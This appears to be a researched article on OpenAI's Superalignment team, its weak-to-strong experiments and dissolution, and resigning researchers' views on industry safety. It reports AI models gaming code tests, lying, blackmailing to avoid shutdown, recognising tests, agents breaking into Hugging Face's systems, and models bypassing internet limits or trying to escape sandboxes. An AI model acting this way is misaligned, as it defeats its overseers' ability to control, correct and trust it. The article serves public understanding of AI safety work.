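# The dissolution of OpenAI's Superalignment team and the verdicts of researchers who resigned

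## What the Superalignment team was and how it ended

The Superalignment team was a research group at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. From July 2023 to May 2024, it studied how people could get AI systems much smarter than themselves to do what people intend. OpenAI had given it four years, but after ten months both of its leaders left on the same day and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that safety at the company had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Other researchers have since made similar statements on leaving OpenAI or its competitor Anthropic.

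### Why researchers expected human supervision to fail

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check its work. In 2023 the main tool for this was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In outline, people compare several answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answer a person would pick. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

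The method depends on people being able to judge which answer is better. In the team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagined an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A reviewer could not tell whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant describes it honestly. Training would still push the assistant towards whatever the reviewer preferred, so the assistant may learn to predict what a human would say about the code instead of telling the truth about it. The two behaviours look identical on every question the reviewer can answer correctly.

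In a footnote to the team's founding announcement, OpenAI also worried that models might generalise less well in use than they had so far, and that they might become able to detect and undermine supervision during training.

### The plan of July 2023

OpenAI published that announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, on 5 July 2023. It named as leaders Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Leike, its head of alignment, who had joined in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The members came from OpenAI's existing alignment team and other groups in the company. In *OpenAI Exodus*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the team's size at about 20 people, based on an interview with Leike. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, could arrive within the decade. It promised the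 effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years.

The team did not plan to solve alignment for superintelligence by hand. It wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system of roughly human level that does alignment research, then run a great many copies of it and let them do most of the remaining work. That moves the difficulty to the first such system, which people would have to align themselves. OpenAI listed what this would take:

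1. **A scalable training method.** Where a task is too hard for people to judge, other AI systems help them judge it (OpenAI called this scalable oversight). The team also wanted to understand how a model extends what it learns from supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise.
2. **Validation.** Automated searches look for bad behaviour in the trained model, and also for bad signs in its internal workings.
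3. **Stress tests.** Researchers deliberately train misaligned models and check whether their own methods catch them.

The stress tests are perhaps the most distinctive item. When a method finds nothing wrong with a model, the model may be sound or the method may have missed a fault. Deliberately planting a fault in a model is a way to check whether the method can find it.

Leike explained the plan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP from soon after the announcement. He pictured AI taking over the research task by task rather than person by person. AI systems would take over running experiments first, since the whole industry was already working on that, and the team would work on automating the vaguer job of deciding which experiments are worth running. He thought AI would have to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks to produce a very large gain. Before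 tackling superintelligence, the automated researchers would work out how to align a slightly better version of themselves, which would do the same for its successor. Leike did not claim to know what the final solution would look like, but he hoped some of it would come with formal guarantees.

Filan objected that a system able to invent new alignment methods would have to be creative, able to plan, and very well informed about how AI systems go wrong. He said such a system already sounded dangerous, and asked what would be left for it to solve if people could align it.

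Leike answered that this is an empirical question about which skills appear first as models grow. Researchers could measure how well a model lies, or how well it could copy itself out of the company's servers, and compare that with how much it helps. He also thought the system would not need long-run goals, because people could give it small, well-defined jobs, such as reading a paper or suggesting the next experiment, and combine the results. Training it that way might make it less capable, but an in-house AI researcher does not have to compete with commercial chatbots, so OpenAI could accept the loss. Filan was not entirely satisfied, because choosing the next experiment well seemed to require keeping the whole four-year aim in view. Leike replied that the aim could go into the instructions while people gave feedback on each step, without waiting years to see how the project turned out.

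The disagreement is about whether AI systems become useful for alignment research before they become dangerous to use for it. Nobody could have settled that in 2023, but the team could test parts of the plan on the models it had.

### Small models supervising large ones

Its first published test was a paper by Burns and colleagues, released on 14 December 2023. There were no superhuman models to experiment on, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger model in place of the superintelligence.

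For each task they did three things. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label fresh examples, mistakes included. They trained a large model on those flawed labels. And, for comparison, they trained the same large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. The measure they cared about was the share of the gap that the large model recovered:

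performance gap recovered = (large model on weak labels − small model) ÷ (large model on correct labels − small model)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the small model gets 60% of the answers right and the large one gets 90% when trained on correct labels. If the large model reaches 75% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. A recovery of zero means it did no better than the small model.

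There was reason to hope for a result above zero, even though the training rewards the large model for reproducing the labels, including their errors. A large model has already picked up most of the relevant knowledge from the text in its initial training. For example, the model doesn't need the supervisor to teach it what a correct inference is, only to learn that correct inferences are the goal.

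The models came from the GPT-4 family, and initial training for the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as for the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from that family, not GPT-2 itself. The results varied widely by task.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | With the best extra technique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 language-classification datasets | About half, typically, for GPT-4 under a GPT-2-level supervisor; about 25% for the smallest supervisor and largest student | Nearly 80%, with a confidence term |
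| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the smallest supervisors; above 40% when the two models were close in size | Clearly better, with models of intermediate size in between |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Roughly 10%, almost never above 20% | Some gain from extra training without labels, still far from the ceiling |

The confidence term, a small addition to the training objective, rewards the large model for keeping its own prediction even when the supervisor's label contradicts it. It greatly improves performance on language tasks, though OpenAI described the result in two ways. The paper's abstract reports performance "close to GPT-3.5-level", while the results section of the company's plain-language summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), places the model typically between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

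The last row of the table matters most for alignment because it covers reward modeling, or predicting people's preferences. This was the experiment closest to how OpenAI was aligning ChatGPT, and the technique that did so well on language tasks did not work there. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, and that aligning those models would take "qualitatively new techniques".

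When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student also often began to learn the supervisor's mistakes during training, so its real accuracy rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Stopping at peak accuracy increased the share of the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on preferences. But identifying that peak requires the correct answers, which future human supervisors by definition won't have. More encouragingly, and to the researchers' surprise, larger students copied the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did.

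They also acknowledged two weaknesses in the analogy. A future system will have read a great deal about how humans think and write, so it may easily imitate human errors, whereas GPT-4 had difficulty imitating a small model's errors. GPT-4 had also seen human-level work on all these tasks in its initial training, which may have made its abilities unusually easy to bring out. Nobody will have superhuman work to include in a future system's training text. Both points suggest that the real problem is harder than the one in the paper, though nobody knows by how much.

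Other researchers went on to study the set-up and the theory behind it. For example, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical bounds on the student's errors and traces the main limits to the quality of the supervisor and the training objective. OpenAI also released code for the experiments and, on the day it published its own paper, opened a $10 million grant programme for outside work on aligning superhuman systems. It made 50 grants, worth about $9.9 million.

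### November 2023 to May 2024

Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, was already in an awkward position when the paper appeared. He sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, and on 17 November 2023 that board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The other directors were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) announced that day that the board had removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and did not mention a dispute over safety.

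Altman's removal lasted days. Of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff, 745 signed a letter threatening to resign. Sutskever also signed, and apologised for his part in the removal. Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, reported his return on 22 November, and Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO just two weeks after*, dated the formal reinstatement to 29 November. D'Angelo stayed on the new board, joined by Bret Taylor as chair and Larry Summers. In a message to staff that OpenAI posted, Altman wrote that he bore Sutskever no ill will, that Sutskever would leave the board, and that the two sides were "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI". He listed research and more investment in safety together as the first of three immediate priorities.

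Six months after those discussions, Hetzner (2024) wrote in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues as another of Sam Altman’s chiefs follows Ilya* that Sutskever had barely been visible since. Accounts differ on whether he was leading the team remotely or had lost access to its work. Either way, the team's more senior leader was largely absent for more than half of its existence.

Other departures followed in early 2024, and Zvi compiled the dates. William Saunders, a member of the team, resigned on 15 February and declined to say why. On 11 April OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, alleging that they had leaked confidential information. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on safety at OpenAI, had left by 18 April because he had lost confidence in the company. Not all of these people were on the Superalignment team, but the team's paper listed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov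 among its ten primary authors. With Sutskever and Leike also gone, at least four of the paper's twelve authors had left OpenAI within about five months of its publication.

Both leaders' departures became public on Tuesday 14 May, the day after OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o. OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki, who had led the development of GPT-4, would succeed him as chief scientist. Altman wrote that Sutskever was going to work on something "personally meaningful". In a warm statement, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can compete with humans across a wide range of tasks) "that is both safe and beneficial". Within hours, Leike posted only "I resigned".

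On Friday 17 May he explained his resignation in a thread on X, which Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. His account of the company's priorities was very different from what his co-leader had said publicly that week.

News that the team had been dissolved also came out that Friday. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024), OpenAI told Bloomberg News that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts instead of keeping it as a separate unit. Quartz reported that the company had given WIRED a similar confirmation. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI also said that the change had begun "weeks ago".

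Bloomberg reported that the team was dissolved after its leaders left, which suggests that their exit caused the breakup. But if OpenAI's own dating is right, the company had started to fold the team into other groups before either leader announced that he was leaving, and Leike resigned from a team that was already being dissolved.

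## What Leike and other leavers concluded about OpenAI

In his thread of 17 May 2024, Leike made claims about how OpenAI divided its attention, staff time and compute (computing power, mostly specialised chips). People often cite the thread as a declaration that the effort to align superintelligence was failing, but he didn't say that anything his team had tried had failed.

### The thread, claim by claim

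| What Leike claimed | What it concerns | What he offered in support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point | Priorities | No example of a decision he had opposed |
| OpenAI should spend much more of its effort on preparing for the next generations of models | Priorities | A list of neglected areas: security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model misbehave), superalignment, confidentiality and societal impact |
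| "We aren't on a trajectory to get there" | A forecast about OpenAI, which rests on the priorities | That these problems are hard to get right |
| His team had been "sailing against the wind", was sometimes short of compute, and found its research harder and harder to do | Resources | His own experience over the past few months, without figures |
| Safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Culture | No examples |

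Leike dated the trouble over compute to the past few months, but he dated the decline in safety culture to "the past years", a period that began before OpenAI set up the team in July 2023. Either he already thought the company had a cultural problem when he agreed to lead its best-known safety project, or he came to see those years differently later. Safety processes also include work beyond alignment research, such as the tests and reviews before a product's release, which other teams handled.

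Only the compute claim is easy to check against records, because OpenAI had promised the team a fixed share and news reports soon alleged that the team never received it. Leike's other claims are judgements. As an executive and team leader, he could see how the leadership set its priorities, but readers of his thread have to take his word for it.

The common reading rests mostly on Leike's sentence about trajectory, which directly follows his list of eight neglected areas, including superalignment. In that sentence, "we" is OpenAI, and "there" is a state in which the company has got all of these problems right. So he was predicting that OpenAI would not be ready if it kept dividing its effort the same way. It's fair to conclude that he thought OpenAI's own alignment work was heading for failure. But the cause he gave was too little effort, and asking for more would have made no sense if he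 believed the methods were hopeless.

Other parts of the thread support this narrower interpretation. Leike listed weak-to-strong generalisation among his team's achievements and wrote that more results were coming. He could have cited the team's own published conclusion that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, but he didn't. Goldman and Kahn reported that he ended by telling OpenAI's remaining employees he was counting on them to change the culture.

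### Leike's later view of alignment

On 28 May, eleven days after the thread, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic, which former OpenAI leaders had founded. His new team worked on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and the automated alignment researcher, more or less the programme he had run at OpenAI. He probably would not have resumed that work so soon if he thought it had failed.

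Leike also spoke positively about the approach in public, both before and after he resigned. In 2023 he told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that it was "pretty likely going to work". One of his reasons was that checking work is often easier than producing it, including in alignment research, so people could supervise AI systems that did much of the labour. After moving to Anthropic, he told TIME that there had been "a lot of good progress in the last year", especially in scalable oversight. The Superalignment team existed for much of that year.

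Leike later had doubts, which he describes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Developers had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. One worry was that this would produce models that pursue goals of their own and hide them. Some early signs were bad. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on the tests meant to check its code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of the early models trained this way would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In early 2025 Leike was nervous enough to write a memo about it inside Anthropic, which he now thinks was too pessimistic.

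He changed his mind largely because of results from automated auditing. In this method, one AI model tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model under test, for example by telling it that someone is about to shut it down, and another model judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved from Opus 4 in May 2025 to Sonnet 4.5 in September, and again to Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

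Leike calls the measure very imperfect but the best available. For example, a model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. His colleagues examined the internal workings of Opus 4.5 for signs of this test awareness and removed a training dataset that had encouraged it. The final model was less aware of tests and better behaved, so he thinks test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. He makes this claim only about Anthropic's models.

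Leike says superalignment is still unsolved. Researchers can read and understand what today's models produce, which he describes as doing alignment "on easy mode". Once they can't, they will be trying to raise a score without being able to look at what it measures. He also reports that Anthropic's scalable-oversight researchers focused for much of 2025 on hard tasks with no clear right answer and made disappointingly little progress, for reasons they don't really understand.

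Leike still proposes the plan of July 2023, which was to build an automated alignment researcher. He believes one is "in sight" because Claude already writes almost all of the research code and reads most of the transcripts. Several branches of alignment research also have a numerical score that an AI system could work to improve, such as the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments. For research that needs taste, which is hard to score, he suggests letting models try many ideas and then replicate the most interesting results.

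A commenter on the post objected that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, while many copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. The copies would make small errors of judgement at every stage of the work, such as what to plot or which pattern to follow up, and nobody could check them all. In the post, Leike answers a related worry by saying that people can understand what a human-level researcher is doing, since alignment is their own field. That helps less when there is far more work than they have time to read, and Leike warns that time may be short because AI has begun to speed up AI research.

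Leike says he is more optimistic about alignment than he has ever been, because of the approach he had pursued at OpenAI. But he helps to lead the work he was judging, and his evidence stops in late 2025.

Leike's complaint about OpenAI is just as serious despite his optimism. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, which quotes Leike's post, also cites the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% given international coordination and heavy investment in safety. He reasons that the risk depends strongly on how hard people try to reduce it. If he is right, a company that puts too little effort into safety is making a grave mistake even if its methods are sound.

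### Sutskever's confidence, and Salib's argument from the departures

In his farewell, Sutskever expressed confidence in OpenAI and its leaders and called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous". Three days later, Leike wrote in his thread that he was concerned OpenAI was not on a trajectory to get safety right.

Sutskever gave no reasons for leaving, and he had been largely absent while Leike's team ran short of compute. But in 2023 he had privately told three board members that he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI", according to an Atlantic article that Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises. He may have changed his mind after Altman's reinstatement, which he eventually supported. In June 2024 he cofounded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only stated product is a safe superintelligence.

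Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, made perhaps the strongest case against OpenAI by an outsider. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib argued that people who thought AI might be catastrophic had good reason to stay at the company. It had the best models to study, excellent staff and immense resources, and they could sound the alarm if a dangerous system appeared. Salib concluded that they would leave only if it was clear that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety work.

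He then tried to rule out other explanations. The team's leaders might have been defending their status after the team became unnecessary, but he thought both could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable. People inside OpenAI might have honestly disagreed about the danger, but he still thought it wildly irresponsible to disband the team ten months after the company had treated the danger as existential. He concluded that either OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously or everyone who had left was delusional.

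The weakest part of Salib's argument is the premise that OpenAI was the best place to do the work. Leike joined Anthropic six days after Salib's article, so a researcher could evidently leave because another laboratory offered better conditions for the same research. That still reflects badly on OpenAI, but less badly than abandoning safety would. Salib also counted Sutskever among the alarmed, although Sutskever had just said publicly that he was confident.

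### Kokotajlo and Saunders on trust

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, worked on its governance team, which dealt more with policy than with training methods, and quit in April 2024. Salib quotes him as having "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". There was little public detail to support this conclusion, but Kokotajlo held it strongly enough to risk his equity by refusing to sign the exit agreement that protected it.

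Some of what later came out about Altman fits Kokotajlo's distrust. The Atlantic reported that before the board removed Altman, directors had found he had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases.

William Saunders was closer to Leike's position, because he had worked on the Superalignment team. He declined to explain his resignation in February 2024 but began to speak publicly that summer. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* that Saunders said in a podcast interview he had not wanted to work for "the Titanic of AI". Saunders had sometimes asked himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic, and had come to think it was more like the Titanic.

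William Saunders, who said he had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. TechTarget reported that he had resigned because he lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that for long periods, security flaws would have allowed employees to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

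That supports one item on Leike's list, security, but is little evidence of whether alignment research was going well. Saunders's broader claim was about speed. He expected OpenAI to answer that it was improving, but said he and other former employees doubted it would be ready in time. He added that every company in the industry had the same incentive to release quickly, so he was not presenting a competitor as a model.

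In August 2024 he and Kokotajlo had also written an open letter supporting SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. OpenAI opposed the bill. They argued that earlier safety lapses had caused no catastrophe only because truly dangerous systems did not exist yet, and that the companies lacked safety processes that could handle such systems.

By then the departures went well beyond the people who had spoken out. In late August, Fortune (2024) listed eight more, including John Schulman, another cofounder. Three of the eight (Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu) had written the weak-to-strong paper with Leike and Sutskever, and their exits meant that seven of its twelve authors had left within nine months of publication. The list doesn't show why each person left, and some may simply have had better offers, but OpenAI could hardly have continued the project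 as before.

### Campbell's testimony in Musk v. Altman

Rosie Campbell stayed until late 2024. She had joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to work on safety policies for its API, which outside developers use to access its models. She later moved to policy research and worked closely with Miles Brundage, who led the company's thinking on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI. In a resignation message to colleagues, quoted by Futurism, she wrote that some of the past year's shifts had "unsettled" her. Brundage had left, OpenAI had dissolved the AGI Readiness team, and she thought she could pursue the company's mission better from outside. The message was mild, and she thanked OpenAI for supporting work on neglected subjects.

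She said more under oath. Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, had sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for allegedly turning a charity into a business that enriched them. His lawyers called Campbell as a witness on 7 May 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her evidence:

- Over her years there, OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products.
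- The directors who joined the board after Altman's reinstatement did not have the same kind of safety experience as those they replaced.
- OpenAI offered the members of the dissolved teams a chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted.
- It would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission without that work.

Campbell, who worked in a different part of the company, made the same complaint about priorities as Leike. Leike had offered only his judgement, but she could describe two changes that outsiders can check: the closure of her team and the new make-up of the board.

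Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell weakened her evidence by conceding that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's. Eight days earlier, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, Musk had agreed that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk and that xAI has the same problem. Campbell's concession doesn't rebut what she said about OpenAI, because a company can neglect safety and still do better than a competitor, but it makes her a poor witness for the idea that Musk's company was safer.

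The lawyers also asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous amounts of compute, like the compute OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products need it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer fits badly with Leike's complaint in his thread that his safety research did not get enough compute, since at least that part of the mission did need it.

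Campbell had taken a position on the case before she testified. In April 2025, she and eleven other former employees asked the court to accept a brief in it. Joining that request isn't necessarily a sign of self-interest, since Todor Markov, another of the twelve, told Fortune (2025) that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

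The jury heard conflicting testimony on whether OpenAI's leaders had been honest and cared about safety. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had removed Altman, testified that the board doubted whether it could trust what he told it. She described repeated crises and a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and called the episode a misunderstanding. Jeremy Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher and board member, testified that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety and that he had not seen the company put profit first. He joined the board in August 2024, after the Superalignment team had been dissolved, so he could not testify firsthand about what Leike had seen there.

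On 18 May 2026 the advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, leaving the safety allegations undecided. Musk said he would appeal.

OpenAI confirmed the end of the Superalignment team on 17 May 2024, and Salib was writing about the team in the past tense five days later. The Mendocino Voice, however, reported that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve the AGI Readiness team and "also" disband the Superalignment team. Campbell's farewell message gives the dissolution of AGI Readiness as a reason for leaving. The testimony behind the report, or the report itself, most likely confused the two events.

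### Robinson on trial and error

David Robinson resigned in the autumn of 2026, more than two years after Leike, and had more evidence to point to when he criticised a system he had helped to write. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports it publishes with major launches, 12 of them according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, which ties dangerous capability levels to required safeguards, according to *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* in the Israeli business paper Globes.

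He made his case in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. His target was iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems in steps and correcting the problems that appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the central claim, that this is trial and error and "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". His argument goes roughly as follows:

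1. A company that improves its safeguards in response to problems must first have the problems.
2. The failures grow as the systems become more capable.
3. At some point a failure could be irreversible, because people would lose control of the system and get no second attempt.
4. Developers therefore have to stop relying on trial and error before they build systems that could fail in that way.

For the third step, Robinson relied on Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano had warned that a rapid rise in AI capabilities could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. If so, Robinson wrote, "the time for trial and error is over".

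His evidence was two incidents that OpenAI had disclosed. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, coordinated during a cybersecurity test and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI tightened its security, a model in training bypassed the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* calls this a failed "kill switch".

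Robinson compared this with a nuclear power station, whose designers assume that someone will eventually make a mistake and add enough backups to stop one error from becoming a disaster. By that standard the later incident is more worrying, because both the restriction on internet access and the automatic shutdown behind it failed, which left the outcome to the people who received the alert. However, the alert did work, and the public knows about the failure because OpenAI reported it.

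The incidents are much better evidence than anything in Leike's thread, but they show more clearly that safeguards failed than why they failed. Robinson blamed a culture of extreme confidence and constant sprints towards the next launch. He also noted that Anthropic had admitted to accidentally disabling some of its own safeguards through wrong settings. That suggests the pace of the whole industry may be at fault, and he said that the companies building this technology were not being nearly careful enough.

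Robinson and Leike agree that alignment is unsolved but differ on whether developers can keep correcting course as they go. In his 2026 post, Leike expected AI systems to improve in small, fairly continuous steps, which would let developers update their safeguards at the same rate. Robinson thinks the failures are already becoming too much for that method to handle.

Each of them can cite Anthropic's own figures. Leike wrote that "agentic misalignment", the kind of behaviour seen in the blackmail scenarios, had fallen to essentially zero in Anthropic's models since Sonnet 4.5. A later model, Opus 5.5, tried to escape its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable. The tests measure different things, so the results don't contradict each other, but they lend some weight to Robinson's point that current tests can't guarantee how a model will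 behave once in use.

Mint quotes two changes he asked for. He wanted AI companies to draw on the safety expertise of other fields, such as nuclear power and aviation. He also said that before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, researchers need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking. The second request is close to what OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team to do. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

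According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson also felt he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but he had found that nearly impossible at the speed OpenAI was moving.

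## Leavers who concluded that no developer is on track

After criticizing OpenAI, Leike moved to Anthropic and resumed much the same research. That made sense if OpenAI was at fault. Other researchers who resigned, including two from Anthropic, blamed much of the problem on the race between AI developers. If they are right, a researcher who moves to a more careful company is still taking part in the race.

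### Brundage and Adler on cutting corners

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board on AGI readiness until October 2024, when he left after more than six years at the company. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't ready either. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable models. He used "ready" to mean able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and for everyone's benefit.

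Brundage qualified this in the next paragraph. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute it, and he said that being on track to be ready in time was a separate question, which depended on safety culture, regulation, the pace of progress and how hard safety turned out to be. So he never said that no developer was on track, only that the remaining gaps were big enough to keep him in AI policy for the rest of his career. He also called recent additions to OpenAI's board a step in the right direction. Campbell's later testimony about the new directors was less favourable, so either the two disagreed or Brundage was thinking of Kolter, who had joined that August.

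He left mostly for reasons related to his own work. OpenAI's limits on publishing had become too tight for him, he wanted to be less biased, and he had already told the executives and the board, but not the public, what he thought the gaps were. He still recommended working at OpenAI to most people who could, especially on safety.

Brundage said companies won't give safety enough attention by default because their private interests differ from society's and they are racing one another. They have trouble proving to one another how careful they are, so "people assume others are going to cut corners to gain an advantage", or expect them to change their minds later. He said this wasn't a comment about OpenAI in particular. He made a similar argument about countries, saying that treating AI as a contest between democracies and autocracies makes corner-cutting more likely, as well as an attack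 on Taiwan, which is central to the supply of AI chips.

He wanted governments to use existing legal powers and laws, such as the EU AI Act, because there was little time to build new institutions. He asked Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute and the bureau that oversees chip exports. He wanted research on how a company could demonstrate safety without giving away its secrets, a problem he compared to verifying arms control agreements. He thought cooperation with autocratic countries was essential even if the West stayed ahead, because those countries had enough hardware to build very sophisticated systems.

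Steven Adler, who had commented on a draft of Brundage's post, left OpenAI late in 2024 after four years. He had led safety research and programmes for product launches and for more speculative long-term systems. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his explanation, posted on 27 January 2025. "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today", he wrote, and the faster the companies raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time. He called the situation "a really bad equilibrium", meaning a state that no participant can improve by changing course alone. Even if one company wanted to be responsible, its competitors could cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to speed up. He wanted regulation, and he hoped the companies would be candid about which rules would stop the race.

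Hardly anyone disputes Adler's first claim, and Leike made the same point a year later. The claim about the race is more contentious, but some evidence for it appeared the same day. The Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed US investors with a model that seemed to match the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. Nolan also reports that Altman called the new competitor "invigorating" and said OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. A competitor's progress had sped up OpenAI's schedule, which was part of what Adler feared, but Altman didn't say that OpenAI would skip any safety work to release sooner.

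### Sharma and Coxon leave Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma's last day at Anthropic was 9 February 2026. In two years there he had studied why AI assistants flatter their users, built defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and written one of the first AI safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use). In his resignation letter, which he republished in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and several other connected crises. He also wrote that he had seen how hard it was for people to act on their values, in himself, in wider society and at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

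Sharma doesn't say what the pressures were. In a footnote he refers to two internal documents that describe them in more detail, but confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them. He never mentions a race between developers, though competition is an obvious candidate, and he doesn't say that Anthropic's alignment work is failing or propose a policy. He thinks human wisdom has to grow as fast as human power, and he planned a period of silence, writing and perhaps a poetry degree. His letter is therefore weak evidence about the race. It does suggest that good intentions weren't enough at Anthropic, since he also praised his colleagues' kindness, integrity and willingness to make difficult decisions.

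Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. In a thread of seven posts published that day, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the thread had 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as Leike's.

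Coxon based his view partly on what he had heard at work. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press say more frightening things in private. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that several Anthropic employees publicly backed him. His colleagues had also begun to speak of "crunchtime" and "endgame", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Revkin (2026) quotes in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*.

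He gave more detail in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said models were becoming harder to monitor and that it was now "just a daily fact" that they can detect when someone is testing them. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His claim that the company was acting irresponsibly is therefore about its decision to race at all, rather than any particular lapse. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly reports that he didn't call the safety work fake but thought it inadequate to the pressure it was under.

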